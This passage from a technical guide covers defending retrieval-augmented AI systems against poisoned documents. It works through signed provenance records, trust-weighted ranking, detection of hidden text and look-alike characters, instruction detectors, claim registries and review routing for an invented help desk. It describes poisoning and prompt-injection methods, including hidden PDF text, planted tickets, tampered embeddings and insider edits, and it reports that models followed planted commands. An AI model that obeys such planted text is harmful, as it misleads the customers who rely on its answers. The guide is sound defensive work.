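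The last-change time and the fetch time also don't reliably show whether a document is current. Re-saving an old wiki page gives it a new last-change time, and a website's owner can make the server report any time they like. The fetch time is reliable as a record of retrieval because the operator's own clock sets it, but a crawler that revisits a three-year-old page records today's date.

The order of versions within one source is a safer basis than dates for deciding which document is current. Version 42 of the hypothetical returns page replaces version 41 if it has the same document name, comes from the same source and arrives through the policy ingester. A document from anywhere else cannot replace it, whatever date it carries. If the wiki contradicts the policy, the system follows the source that the operator ranked higher. If a limit will change on a future date, a policy editor can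 enter that date in a separate field, and a second person approves the date and the text together.

Any date in a chunk still reaches the language model, which may rely more on the passage that looks newer. The application can reduce this effect by giving the model only current versions and labelling each passage with its source and status from the record.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

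RAND's *Data Provenance* lists many ways to validate a document, from watermarks to forensic analysis. Hashes and signatures are the ones that a program can apply to everything it ingests with little computation. SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns a text of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing "30 days" to "90 days" in the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash.

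The invented record has two hashes because a file contains more than the words a reader sees. Staff can use the hash of the file to compare it with the source's copy, while the hash of the extracted text identifies the text the model will receive. If a program strips invisible characters before computing the second hash, it must index the stripped text too. Otherwise, the model will still receive hidden words that the hash does not cover.

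A hash reveals a change only if the attacker cannot replace the hash too. Someone with write access to a database that holds both the text and its hash can edit the text and compute a new hash. To make such a change detectable, the ingester digitally signs the record, including the hash, with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to produce one. An attestation is a provenance record signed in this way.

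Some systems use HMAC, a faster method in which one secret key both creates and checks the code attached to a record. Any server that can check these codes can also forge them, and that may include the exposed question-answering program. The time saved hardly justifies this risk, since Kapelinski and Kreutz measured 56 microseconds for a signature of the common Ed25519 type and 29 for HMAC. Signing all 500,000 chunks of the invented help desk with Ed25519 would take 28 seconds.

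If an attacker copied the signed record of a genuine policy chunk onto a planted ticket, the signature would still verify, so the verifier has to hash the chunk it holds and compare the result with the signed hash. Checks finish and the chunk first becomes visible after the ingester has signed the record, so the operator should add a new signed entry for each of these events, linked to the original record by its hash, and leave the original unchanged.

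A publisher's signature protects against forgeries in that publisher's name. The operator's signature, which the ingester adds when a page arrives, shows only that nobody has changed the text since then, and the ingester would sign a forged supplier page like any other. Neither signature is evidence that the text is true. Few publishers sign ordinary web pages, so most deployments will have to combine the operator's signature with a check that the page came from the expected domain over an encrypted connection.

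For the same reason, the operator of the hypothetical help desk should not sign a guessed source for its 9,000 chunks of unknown origin, because the signature would make the guess look like evidence. Staff can instead mark the source as unknown, or find the original files and ingest them again.

### Standards from software and media

Software distributors have long faced a similar problem, since an attacker can tamper with a program anywhere between the developer and the user. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) describes how the distributors' standards could apply to a retrieval system.

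In-toto attaches a signed statement to each step of a process. The invented returns page would have statements for fetching, parsing, chunking and embedding, each with the hashes of that step's input and output. If the parser's output does not match the chunker's input, somebody changed the text in between. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of assurance that an operator can use to specify how well a supplier or an internal team must protect the process that produces the records.

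C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, binds images, video and audio to signed information about their origin and editing. It covers the period before the operator fetches the content, but only if the publisher takes part. All three were built for other material, so an operator has to adapt them to documents and chunks. They also don't protect against insiders, because a false policy that an authorised editor publishes through the normal process will have valid provenance records.

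### Ranking by trust

The first version of Patil's preprint *RAGShield* (April 2026) combines signed records with a ranking that favours trusted sources. It is designed for government assistants that answer questions about taxes and benefits. Kapelinski and Kreutz note that the current version addresses a different problem. That problem appears to be altered numbers, judging by a title listed in *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026).

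RAGShield's record holds a content hash, the source, a trust tier, the fingerprint of the signing key, one timestamp and the signature. The tiers are 1.0 for authoritative texts such as the US Code, 0.8 for agency publications, 0.6 for reports and memos between agencies, 0.3 for public comments, and 0.1 for unsigned or unknown material. The signature covers the hash, the source and the time but not the tier, so someone who can edit the metadata could raise a document from 0.1 to 1.0 without invalidating the signature. An operator can avoid this by looking up the tier in a protected list of sources, since the source is signed.

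Most publishers do not yet sign documents, so Patil also proposes a gradual start. The maximum score is 0.5 for a document whose web address the system has verified, 0.6 for one with a hash fixed at ingestion, 0.8 for one that several official sources support, and 1.0 only for one with full attestation. Patil designed the levels below 1.0 but did not build them.

The ranking multiplies similarity by trust. For a question *q* and a document *d* with trust τ(*d*),

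score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) · τ(*d*)^α,

where α sets how much trust counts. At α = 0 it has no effect. Take the earlier example of a planted chunk, in which the system shows the model two chunks. Suppose that in the invented deployment the planted chunk is a customer ticket, the packing advice comes from the wiki and the true limit from the policy repository.

| Chunk (invented deployment) | Similarity | Trust | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.25 | Score at α = 1 |
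|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted ticket, "90 days" | 0.86 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Packing advice | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Policy, "30 days" | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Without weighting, the model receives the planted ticket and the packing advice. With either of the other settings, the policy replaces the ticket.

Patil's main test used α = 1, which penalizes low-tier documents severely. A ticket that contains the only good solution to a customer's problem, with a similarity of 0.90, would score 0.27. Any policy chunk with a similarity above 0.27 would outrank it, and with some embedding models that includes chunks on unrelated subjects. At α = 0.25, the same ticket scores 0.67 and loses only to policies reasonably close to the question. An operator should choose α by testing it on real questions that only low-tier documents can answer.

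The application can also apply the weighting too late. If the database returns only the two most similar chunks and the application then applies the formula, the policy is already missing from the results. The application could fetch 50 chunks first, but an attacker who plants 50 tickets can fill that list too. Searching each collection separately and merging the results guarantees that some policy chunks are ranked.

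For sensitive questions, RAGShield sets a minimum tier of 0.8 on legal and medical subjects, 0.6 on financial ones and 0.3 on procedures. The invented question about returns would probably count as procedural, so the planted ticket, at exactly 0.3, would still qualify. Both measures fail against an insider, because a false policy page has a trust of 1.0 and keeps its full similarity score. The six policy editors' accounts are therefore the most valuable ones to steal.

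RAGShield therefore also compares each new document with those already in the index. It flags documents that cover the same subject as an authoritative text without being nearly identical to it, documents that have too few close neighbours, and documents that are far from the average for their subject. Other layers label the passages in the prompt with their trust level and log each answer.

### What stopped the attacks in RAGShield's test

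Patil tested the design on 500 Wikipedia passages with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. In a further test, Patil replaced 20 of the passages with copies that differed in a single number.

| Attacker | No defence | Signed records only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Forger with an invalid signature | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Someone who hides text in a file | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
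| Insider with a valid key | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Insider who adapts to the defence | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Insider who replaces existing documents | Not reported | Not reported | 17.5% |

Signed records stopped everyone without a valid key but did not hinder insiders who had one. This follows almost directly from the design, because the system rejects documents with missing or invalid signatures. The number of attack documents would not change the result, as long as the keys are safe and every document goes through the check.

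Provenance contributes less to the zeros in the last column than it seems to. When Patil ran the comparisons with existing documents without signatures, the success rate was also 0% for the first five attackers. Trust weighting had no measurable effect of its own either, since attack success stayed at 0% when α was 0. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) also weights provenance in its ranking, and reports that attack success fell from 79% to 1% against an attacker who does not adapt. That result is for three layers combined, two of which recover the right answer only while planted texts are a minority of the top-*k*.

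The 17.5% for replaced documents (95% confidence interval 12.9% to 23.4%) is the most useful result in the test, because editing indexed documents was the only attack RAGShield failed to stop. RAGShield ran its comparisons only on new documents, so it treated the altered ones as part of its trusted baseline. The altered documents would have been hard to catch anyway, since their average similarity to the originals was 0.9964.

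Patil's main remedy, which the test did not include, is to fix the hash of every document at deployment and require a new attestation for any change. This would catch an edit made directly in the database, but not a false version 42 that an authorised editor publishes in the usual way with a fresh signature. High-tier documents therefore still need approval from a second person.

The figures come from one author and a very small corpus. The program used HMAC to simulate Ed25519 signatures, and the two competing defences were also simulations. The percentages are shares of all 200 questions, although each kind of attack used only 8 to 20 documents, so they are not comparable with PoisonedRAG's 97%, which counts only targeted questions. Patil also reports no false alarms, but the test included no legitimate new documents. A genuine new policy on an old subject would fit the pattern that RAGShield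 treats as a possible contradiction, so operators should expect some false alarms.

### Why the share of signed documents gives no bound

Patil also states a theorem. If a share *p* of the documents has valid attestations and the attacker cannot forge one, then

attack success rate ≤ (1 − *p*) × success rate without the defence.

If 90% of documents were attested, attacks would succeed at most a tenth as often as before. The proof assumes that attackers can work only in the unattested part and that their influence is proportional to the size of that part.

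If the system refuses every unsigned document, an outsider's text never gets in, and the attack's success rate is zero whatever *p* is. If one route accepts unsigned documents, the planted text gets in and is ranked only by its similarity to the query, so signed documents on other subjects do nothing to keep it out of the prompt.

PoisonedRAG provides a counterexample. Its attacker added 500 texts to a corpus of 2.7 million and succeeded for 97% of the targeted questions on Natural Questions. If all the original texts had been signed and the 500 had entered through a route that did not require signatures, *p* would be 99.98%, and the theorem would limit the success rate to about 0.02%. But the ranking would be the same, so the success rate would still be 97%. Trust weighting might lower it, but Patil explicitly bases the bound on refusing documents at ingestion, not on the ranking.

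A correct bound on the attacker's success rate depends on *e*, the share of targeted questions for which the search can return an unsigned document. An attacker who cannot sign documents fails on all other questions, so the success rate is at most *e*. If the invented help desk signs everything except customer tickets but searches all four collections together, *e* is 1. If it answers questions about company policy from the policy collection alone, those questions no longer count toward *e*. If everything is signed, outsiders and forgers have a success rate of zero, provided that the signing rule covers every route and every future document.

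### Signing the embeddings

The hash of a text does not reveal changes to its embedding, the list of numbers used to search for it. Someone with write access to the database could change only the embedding of the invented returns policy, so that the search no longer finds it for questions about returns, while the text still matches its hash.

Wanger studied a different use of the same weakness, in which an insider hides stolen data in the embeddings and takes it out through a backup. He surveyed the documentation for seven vector stores and found none with a built-in check on stored embeddings. He then tested whether two standard anomaly detectors could find the changes. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect, the better detector's score for added noise ranged from about 0.5 with one embedding model to 0.92 with another. Scores for small rotations of the embedding stayed near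 0.5 throughout, and an attacker who knew the detectors could evade them. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* gives a more favourable account than the preprint, reporting that the detectors reliably caught added noise, rescaling and shifts.

In VectorPin, Wanger's proposed defence, the ingestion service signs a record when the model produces an embedding. The record contains the hash of the text, the hash of the embedding, the name of the model and one timestamp. Any later change to the embedding's numbers produces a different hash, however the change looks. The verifier distinguishes an altered embedding, which calls for quarantine, from a changed source text, which may be a routine edit. It detects an altered embedding only if the application passes it the stored numbers; checking the signature alone will miss the change.

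The protection follows from the design, and Wanger, who works at the security company ThirdKey, presents it as such and not as an experimental result. It has limits that matter for poisoning:

- A false document that the model embeds normally gets a valid signature, as does anything signed with a stolen key.
- The basic record does not specify where a chunk belongs. An attacker could copy version 40 of the invented returns policy back into the index, with its genuine signature, and every check would pass. VectorPin has optional signed fields for the collection and the chunk, and an operator should fill them in, add the document version and compare it with a list of current versions.
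- The hash needs exactly the same numbers back. A database that compresses or rescales embeddings when it stores them could trigger false alarms, so the operator should store, read and verify a few test chunks first.

Wanger recommends in-toto for the steps before embedding and VectorPin from embedding onward. The invented help desk could reasonably start with signed document records and add VectorPin later, because VectorPin protects against someone who can already write to the database, and far more people can write to the sources.

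### Shared ledgers and answers with proofs

All these designs depend on an operator who holds the signing key. *D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single operator with groups of experts, one for each subject. A member proposes a document together with its sources. The other members compare the two, and the document enters the database if at least 70% of the group approve. The group then stores hashes of the document and its sources on a blockchain, a shared log that no single member can rewrite unnoticed.

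Voting could stop a lone insider, which signatures cannot do, but it takes much more reviewing time. At the invented help desk, which has six policy editors, a 70% threshold means five votes per document. At five minutes per vote, checking the 40 new policy documents each day would take 16 hours and 40 minutes of work, five times as much as with one reviewer.

D-RAG also hides who proposed a document. Proposers prove cryptographically that they are members without revealing which member they are, so that reviewers judge the text without bias. After an attack, however, nobody could look up the other documents the same person had proposed, and the author field of the provenance record would be empty. Andersen and colleagues measured running times and how well a language model ranked documents for six questions. They did not test whether planted documents would pass review.

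A system with almost the same name, dRAG, leaves the documents with their owners and keeps a reliability score for each owner on the public Ethereum blockchain (*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, 2025). Designs like these make most sense when several organisations share a knowledge base and none trusts another to run it. A single company can detect rewritten records more cheaply by sending signed entries to a log on a separate machine.

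Other proposals attach the evidence to each answer. In the transcript of Mindstone's talk *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, the speaker suggests giving every passage a cryptographic code so that a user can trace an answer back to it. The method would detect only changes made after the system had registered the passage. The speaker hopes it will stop 58% to 60% of attacks, but describes no test behind that figure. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) specifies a similar idea in more detail, with signed receipts that an auditor can check, but it is also a design study.

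Some researchers also prove that the search itself ran correctly. *TrustRAG* (2026) cites a system that took 96 seconds to produce such a proof on a 37 GB dataset and 3 seconds to check it. The proof would not expose a planted chunk that ranks first on similarity, because returning that chunk is the correct result.

The hypothetical help desk can get much of the practical benefit from a signed log that lists, for each answer, the identifiers and hashes of the chunks in the prompt. If staff later find that a ticket was false, they can look up every customer who received an answer based on it.

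## Checking a document before it is admitted

A provenance record shows where a document came from, but a document from a known source can still contain a hidden command or a false figure, so an operator has to examine the text too. No single test finds both problems, so it makes sense to run several, starting with those that use the fewest resources so that fewer documents reach the more demanding ones. A document that fails goes into quarantine, where the system stores it but keeps it out of search results.

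| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and source validation | Forged sources, unexpected file types | Anything sent through a valid account | Milliseconds |
| Visible text against extracted text | Hidden passages, disguised characters | False statements in plain sight | Milliseconds to clean the text, about a minute to compare it with an image of the page |
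| Instruction detector | Commands aimed at the model | False facts | False alarms |
| Perplexity filter | Garbled text | Fluent text | One pass through a small language model |
| Comparison with trusted documents | Figures that contradict a known value | Claims with no second source | Building and updating a list of known values |
| Human review | Errors that a knowledgeable reader notices | Plausible errors that nobody looks up | Minutes of staff time |

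### Validating the file and its source

The ingestion program should first refuse file types that it doesn't expect from the source, such as a spreadsheet from a source that supplies web pages. It should also refuse files whose contents don't match their extension, and encrypted files, which the later checks cannot read. It can then open the rest in an isolated process without credentials, in case a malformed file exploits a flaw in the parser.

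The source check compares the sender, domain or signature with the operator's list. Patil estimates that hashing a document takes 1 millisecond and verifying a signature takes 0.1. If the hash matches the current version in the index, the document has not changed and can skip the remaining checks. A match with an older version deserves attention because somebody may be restoring an outdated rule.

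### Text that readers cannot see

A person who opens a PDF sees an image of the page, while a parser reads the characters stored in the file, and an attacker can make the two differ. Text in a PDF may have the same colour as the background, sit behind a picture or outside the visible page, or belong to a layer that is switched off. A doctored font can also display letters as blanks. Web pages can hide text in similar ways, and their styling can also hide whole elements. Word has a formatting option for hidden text. Standard parsing libraries also extract comments and file properties, so these can reach the model too (tianpan.co, 2026).

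Other methods leave the text visible but change its characters. Zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, can split a word so that a filter no longer recognises it. Look-alike letters from another alphabet, marks that reverse the reading direction and stray accents have a similar effect.

In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) present PhantomText, a toolkit that applies 19 such techniques to Word, HTML and PDF files. They tested it on five popular data loaders, the programs that extract text for a retrieval system, and report that 74.4% of attacks succeeded across 357 scenarios. This figure measures how often attacks got past the loaders, not how often a model then gave a false answer. In separate tests on six complete systems, including NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants, they also report high success rates.

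Normalisation removes most of this material before anything else examines the text:

1. Discard file properties, comments and elements that the page does not display, unless the operator has a reason to index them.
2. Delete zero-width characters and direction overrides. Persian and several Indian scripts need some of these characters, so the rule has to depend on the language.
3. Convert variant forms of a character to one standard form. Unicode's standard conversion leaves a Cyrillic "а" distinct from a Latin "a", so the program also needs a table of look-alikes. It is safer to flag words that mix alphabets than to rewrite them, which could damage genuine names.
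4. Run the remaining checks on the cleaned text, and index that same text.

The checking program should start from the output of the parser that feeds the index, because parsers differ. Murray (2025) reports in *PhantomLint* that the common tool pdftotext ignores text in a switched-off PDF layer, but that ChatGPT could read it. The documentation for the *PhantomText Toolkit*'s scanner lists detection of four kinds of disguised characters, but not of transparent or zero-size text.

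The amount that normalisation removes is itself a warning sign. The first version of RAGShield measures it as

δ = 1 − (length after normalisation) / (length before),

blocks a document when δ is above 20%, and flags it above 5%. Suppose a supplier page in the invented deployment yields 4,000 characters, 60 of them in a hidden sentence that gives a 90-day return limit. Then δ is 1.5%, and the page passes. The sentence does no harm if the index receives the cleaned text, but nobody learns that a supplier's site is hiding text. Flagging any complete hidden sentence would be a better rule for PDFs and Word files. Web pages need more tolerance, because many of them legitimately hide menus and the answers in a list of questions until the visitor clicks. Patil's thresholds are also largely untested, since the implementation notes for the normaliser mention only zero-width characters.

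A searchable scan usually consists of an image with an invisible layer of text on top, so a rule against invisible text would reject all of the scan's text. The check should instead compare the text layer with what the image shows.

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, makes this comparison. It looks for passages that resemble ten stock phrases, such as requests for a positive review, and renders that part of the page as an image. It then runs optical character recognition (OCR) on the image and lists the words that appear only in the extracted text. This works regardless of how the text was hidden, and the tool can check Word files once they are converted to PDF. PhantomLint found the hidden prompts in all 26 synthetic test files and in all 113 real documents that had them. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers and took 44 to 68 seconds per document on a laptop.

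A hidden sentence about a 90-day return limit resembles none of the stock phrases, so PhantomLint would not compare it with the image. Its perfect score on real documents is also somewhat inflated, because Murray found most of them by searching the web for similar phrases. An operator who wants to find hidden facts has to compare every passage with the image and should expect more false alarms, because all three of Murray's false alarms came from OCR errors. At 68 seconds each, the invented help desk's 1,000 daily documents would take one laptop 19 hours. OCR is therefore better reserved for PDFs, Word files and web pages where normalisation removed something unusual.

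### Passages that look like instructions

Instruction detectors are small models trained to recognise commands aimed at a language model. Zhang and colleagues found that they do little against false facts. It is harder for an operator to judge how many harmless documents a detector will flag, which depends heavily on the kind of document.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured false alarms on tool outputs, the text that programs return to an AI agent. ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another. Across all the detectors, false-alarm rates on such outputs ranged from 0% to over 90%. Detectors that did badly on one of the benchmarks tended to do badly on the other, but results on ordinary text did not predict results on either benchmark.

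Contracts are also hard to screen because they consist largely of instructions. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven detectors on contracts with planted commands for an AI reviewer. Some flagged nearly everything and others almost nothing, and none outperformed a simple list of search patterns on every measure. Upgrading did not reliably help, since ProtectAI v2 raised more than ten times as many false alarms as v1.

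Help-desk material has the same problem. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a set of combined defences flagged 5.7% of harmless retrievals, mostly because legitimate text, such as technical documentation, contained instruction-like language. At that rate, the invented help desk would quarantine 57 harmless documents a day, which would take nearly five hours to read at five minutes each.

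Published scores are therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a particular knowledge base, and an operator should test it on a few hundred clean documents from each source. Tests for missed attacks should place the command inside a real document. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that scoring bare commands gave invalid results, because a detector in use only receives commands that are embedded in documents. In the same work, a detector trained on one kind of text flagged nearly every document of another kind because it had learned to recognise the subject matter instead of the attack. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) notes that clean test documents seeded with suspicious words may understate false alarms on realistic text, so these are not enough on their own.

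On the web pages in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a small specialised detector cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, against $18.95 to $180.61 for frontier models, and outperformed every general model on raw HTML. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 1.35% to 7.40% across page formats. The detector shares its name with the benchmark, so it may suit those pages unusually well. The experiments also give a good reason to screen documents separately instead of trusting the answering model to ignore commands. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted command, the same model flagged the page as an attack when its only task was detection.

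### Odd wording and the limits of perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens (words or parts of words) *t*₁ … *t*ₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁) ),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose scores low and random strings of words score high, so a filter can reject everything above a threshold.

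Perplexity filters work on attacks that optimise a text for the search without regard to readability. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* notes that a trivial perplexity filter reaches an AUC of at least 0.9 on such texts, meaning that a randomly chosen planted text has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one at least nine times in ten. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, also found that the filter caught these texts, but it could not separate readable planted documents from clean ones.

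In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), fluent planted passages had a mean perplexity of 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1), while clean Wikipedia passages averaged 29.0 (standard deviation 101.1). The planted passages therefore fall within the most ordinary part of the clean range. On financial documents, they were more fluent than the clean text. A filter that rejects high scores would remove unusual but genuine passages and keep the attack, and one that rejects low scores would remove the most clearly written genuine text. Any current language model can write fluent falsehoods, so a perplexity filter is worth running only as a low-compute way to remove garbled text, including failed OCR and clumsy attacks.

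### Why embeddings miss a changed number

A more direct way to find false facts is to compare a new document with those the operator already trusts. Retrieval systems already use embeddings, which can make this comparison, but embeddings barely change when a number does. The second version of RAGShield is about this weakness. Patil changed a tax deduction by 50,000 dollars, and the original and altered passages still had a cosine similarity of about 0.9998. A detector with a threshold of 0.05 caught none of 174 altered pairs. In 100 pairs made from real publications of the US tax agency, the IRS, the average similarity was 0.9996 and the lowest was 0.9974.

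Patil also offers a proof. Many embedding models compute a vector *h*ᵢ for each token and average them:

*e* = (1/*n*) Σ *h*ᵢ.

If an edit changes only the vector of token *j*, from *h*ⱼ to *h*ⱼ′, the embedding of a passage of *n* tokens moves by ‖*h*ⱼ − *h*ⱼ′‖ / *n*. In a 200-token passage, the embedding moves 1/200 as far as the token's vector does.

The weak step in this argument is the assumption that the other vectors stay the same. Nearly all current embedding models are transformers, in which each token's vector depends on the tokens around it. Changing "30" to "90" can therefore alter the vectors for "days", "return" and every other word. If these vectors all moved by a similar amount in the same direction, dividing by *n* would no longer make the total change small. The conclusion therefore rests on the measurements, which show that the total change is small in practice.

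The measurements need one correction. The proof concerns the distance between two embeddings, but Patil's tables report 1 − cos. For embeddings of length 1, the two are related by

‖*e* − *e*′‖ = √(2(1 − cos)).

The least similar IRS pair differs by 0.0026 on the measure used in the tables but by 0.072 in distance, so a detector that used distance with a threshold of 0.05 would have flagged it. That detector would probably still be useless in practice, since an innocent rewording can easily move an embedding further than that.

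*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) independently supports Patil's finding. It tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", a model had to place "20%" closer to the question than "5%". The average accuracy was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. MiniLM, the model in RAGShield's first version, scored between 49% and 53% depending on how the numbers were written. Larger models did somewhat better, and the best single result was 74%, on decimals such as 0.8. The study does not replicate Patil's finding, because judging which number is larger is harder than noticing that a number has changed.

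The first version of RAGShield claimed that raising 15,000 dollars to 15,500 would shift the embedding enough to reveal the change. This is implausible given its settings. The contradiction check flagged only similarities between 0.55 and 0.92, and passages with one altered number scored 0.9964, above that range. Any alarms on false figures more likely came from other differences in the wording.

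### Checking the claim itself

The second version of RAGShield compares the numbers directly. Suppose someone in the invented deployment changes the policy's return limit from 30 to 90 days.

1. **Extract the claim.** Text patterns find each number and link it to the quantity it describes, here "return limit: 90 days". If the sentence does not name the quantity, the program looks for it in the heading or the surrounding text.
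2. **Look it up in a registry.** The registry lists known values and where each came from. For the invented return limit, it holds 30 days from the current policy and 30 days from the terms of sale that the legal department maintains.
3. **Compare independent sources.** The value that most sources support counts as correct, and a passage that departs from it becomes disputed. With only two sources, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which.
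4. **Check the update calendar.** The IRS announces new amounts in October or November, so a change in March goes to a person for review. If the invented company revises its return limit only in January, an edit in October gets the same treatment.

Patil estimates that the check takes about 7 milliseconds per document and that a registry of 50,000 claims takes up about 5 MB. In the main test, on 2,742 IRS passages, the check missed none of 430 altered claims, while a detector that used only embeddings missed 351.

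The result of zero applies only to claims with a second source, because Patil built the attacks only from those. They made up 86 of the 199 quantities in the registry. Patil did not test the other 113, and a company's knowledge base may well have a higher share of rules that appear in only one document. For such rules, the operator can add a second value to the registry from a source outside the index, such as a signed contract or a printed tariff.

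The second source also has to be correct and independent. A false price in the wiki table that the invented policy pages import would appear in both places and seem confirmed, so the registry should use the parent field to count such copies as one source. In one of Patil's experiments, the detection rate fell from 83.3% with three unaltered sources to 45.8% when all three were falsified. The 83.3% rate is hard to reconcile with the perfect result in the main test.

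Extraction is the most fragile step. On the IRS passages, the program attached some quantity to 99.8% of the numbers, but the last gains came from catch-all patterns, and an attached quantity can be the wrong one. In a test on just 12 passages, 83.3% of the extracted claims were right. Of 139 attempts by an attacker who knew the defence, 43 succeeded, all because the program failed to recognise a number in an unusual form, such as one written in words. Current models read numbers in words without difficulty, although Patil argues that such forms also confuse the answering model. A converter for written-out and abbreviated numbers would have stopped 27 of the 43. The other 16 expressed an amount as a percentage of another, which requires arithmetic to work out.

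There is also little evidence on false alarms. Patil reports none on 100 Wikipedia passages, but these contained no claims of the kind the program extracts. Genuine updates are the likely cause of false alarms. When the IRS publishes a new amount, the correct document contradicts every older source in the registry, just as a false one would. An attacker can also wait for the month in which a change is due on the calendar. The safest rule is to change a value in the registry only when the source that sets it publishes a new figure and a person has confirmed that figure.

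For edits to existing documents, a line-by-line comparison with the last approved version is simpler and more complete than the claim check. It shows when "30" became "90" and when "with a receipt" became "without a receipt", which a check on numbers would miss. It takes milliseconds and needs no registry. But new documents have no earlier version, so they still need the claim check.

A language model could compare statements in ordinary prose, including those without numbers. Patil rejects this method as slow, open to manipulation by the text being checked, and wrong in 10% to 30% of simple numerical comparisons. Patil cites no study for those error rates, and current models are probably more accurate. The risk of manipulation remains, so a system can reasonably use a model's verdict to refer a document to a person, but should not use it to admit a document that another check has stopped.

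### When a person should read the document

Human review is the slowest check, but only a person can phone someone to ask whether a rule has really changed. A person should read a document when it changes a figure or condition in a trusted source, contradicts a higher-ranked source, changes a value outside the calendar, contains a hidden sentence, or triggers the instruction detector. Unusual embeddings can also justify review, though they are more informative for a whole batch than for one document.

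Reviewers need to see the cleaned text together with anything that normalisation removed, because the original file may look harmless on screen. They also need the changed lines, the provenance record and any trusted passage that contradicts the document. No one may review their own change. Reviewers should confirm disputed facts using contact details already on file, since a forged supplier page may carry the forger's telephone number.

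Reading a random sample of documents that passed every check is also useful, because it can reveal that a filter has stopped working. If staff read 300 in a month and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of admitted documents contain errors of the kind they would notice. Sampling does not protect against a single planted document, because 1% of the invented help desk's intake would still be ten documents a day.

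### Routing rules for the invented help desk

The four sources in the invented deployment need different treatment because different people can write to them.

| Source (invented deployment) | Automatic checks | Sent to quarantine | Read by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy repository, 40 a day | Signature, comparison with the last approved version, claim check | Every change until a second person approves it | All 40 |
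| Company wiki, 200 a day | Normalisation, instruction detector, claim check against policy | Pages that contradict a policy or contain commands to the model | About 10 |
| Customer tickets, 300 a day | Normalisation, instruction detector, claim check against policy | Resolutions that state a different policy figure | About 12 |
| Supplier pages, 460 a day | Domain check, normalisation, OCR where text was hidden, instruction detector, claim check | Hidden sentences, and changed prices or contact details | About 23 |

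At five minutes per document, these 85 reviews take 7 hours and 5 minutes, roughly one full-time job. The estimate assumes that the checks flag 4% to 5% of the documents from the three less trusted sources. If the instruction detector flagged 30.1% of them, as ProtectAI v2 did on one set of tool outputs, it alone would produce 289 reviews a day, which would take 24 hours. Staff would start approving documents unread, so an operator should replace a detector that behaves like this or limit it to sources where it works.

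Tickets should never supply values to the registry, however many give the same one. Otherwise an attacker could override the policy by sending three tickets that all give a 90-day limit. Wiki edits to the imported price table follow the policy rule, so a second person approves each one.

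## Deciding when a new document becomes searchable

Checking a new document can take a millisecond if the check is a hash, or several hours if a person has to approve the text. Customers keep asking questions in the meantime, so the operator has to decide whether the system may answer from a document before its checks finish. There are four possible policies.

| Policy | How long searches can return unchecked text | Delay for a clean document | If the checker stops working |
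|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Indefinitely | None | No change |
| Hold until checked | Never | The full checking time | New documents stop appearing |
| Publish while checking | Until the check finishes | None | The same as publishing at once |
| Publish with a deadline | Until the check finishes or the deadline passes | None at first, but the document disappears for a while if its check is late | New documents appear briefly and then disappear |

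Under the hold policy, every new document starts in quarantine, even if no check has flagged it. Publishing a document while checking it, with or without a deadline, gives it provisional visibility, which means searches can return it for a limited time before its checks finish.

### Which policy suits which source

Holding suits any source that changes slowly compared with the time its checks take, such as policy documents, manuals, closed tickets and most web pages. Suppose an ingestion program runs at intervals of *I* and the checks take *C*. A change waits *I*/2 on average for the next run, so the average staleness is *I*/2 + *C* with holding and *I*/2 with the other three policies.

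The assistant in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), which serves a scientific facility, updates its index once a day. A change therefore waits 12 hours on average to become searchable, and a one-minute check would add about 0.1% to that wait. The invented help desk runs its ingesters hourly, so the same check would add 3% to an average wait of 30 minutes. Users would hardly notice the extra delay in either case.

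Publishing a document immediately is reasonable if its text has already been approved, for example when staff rebuild the index and the document's hash matches the approved version. A trusted source is not enough, because signed records did nothing to stop insiders with valid keys in Patil's test.

Provisional visibility is worth considering when a delay of minutes would make the answer useless. *LiveVectorLake* (2026) gives examples of time-sensitive sources: incident dashboards that change every minute, market feeds that change within seconds, and security advisories. Hiding documents that are still unchecked after a deadline limits the exposure if the checker falls behind. Omitting the deadline makes sense only where temporarily losing a genuine document would be worse than showing a false one, as might be true of an incident log with a few known authors.

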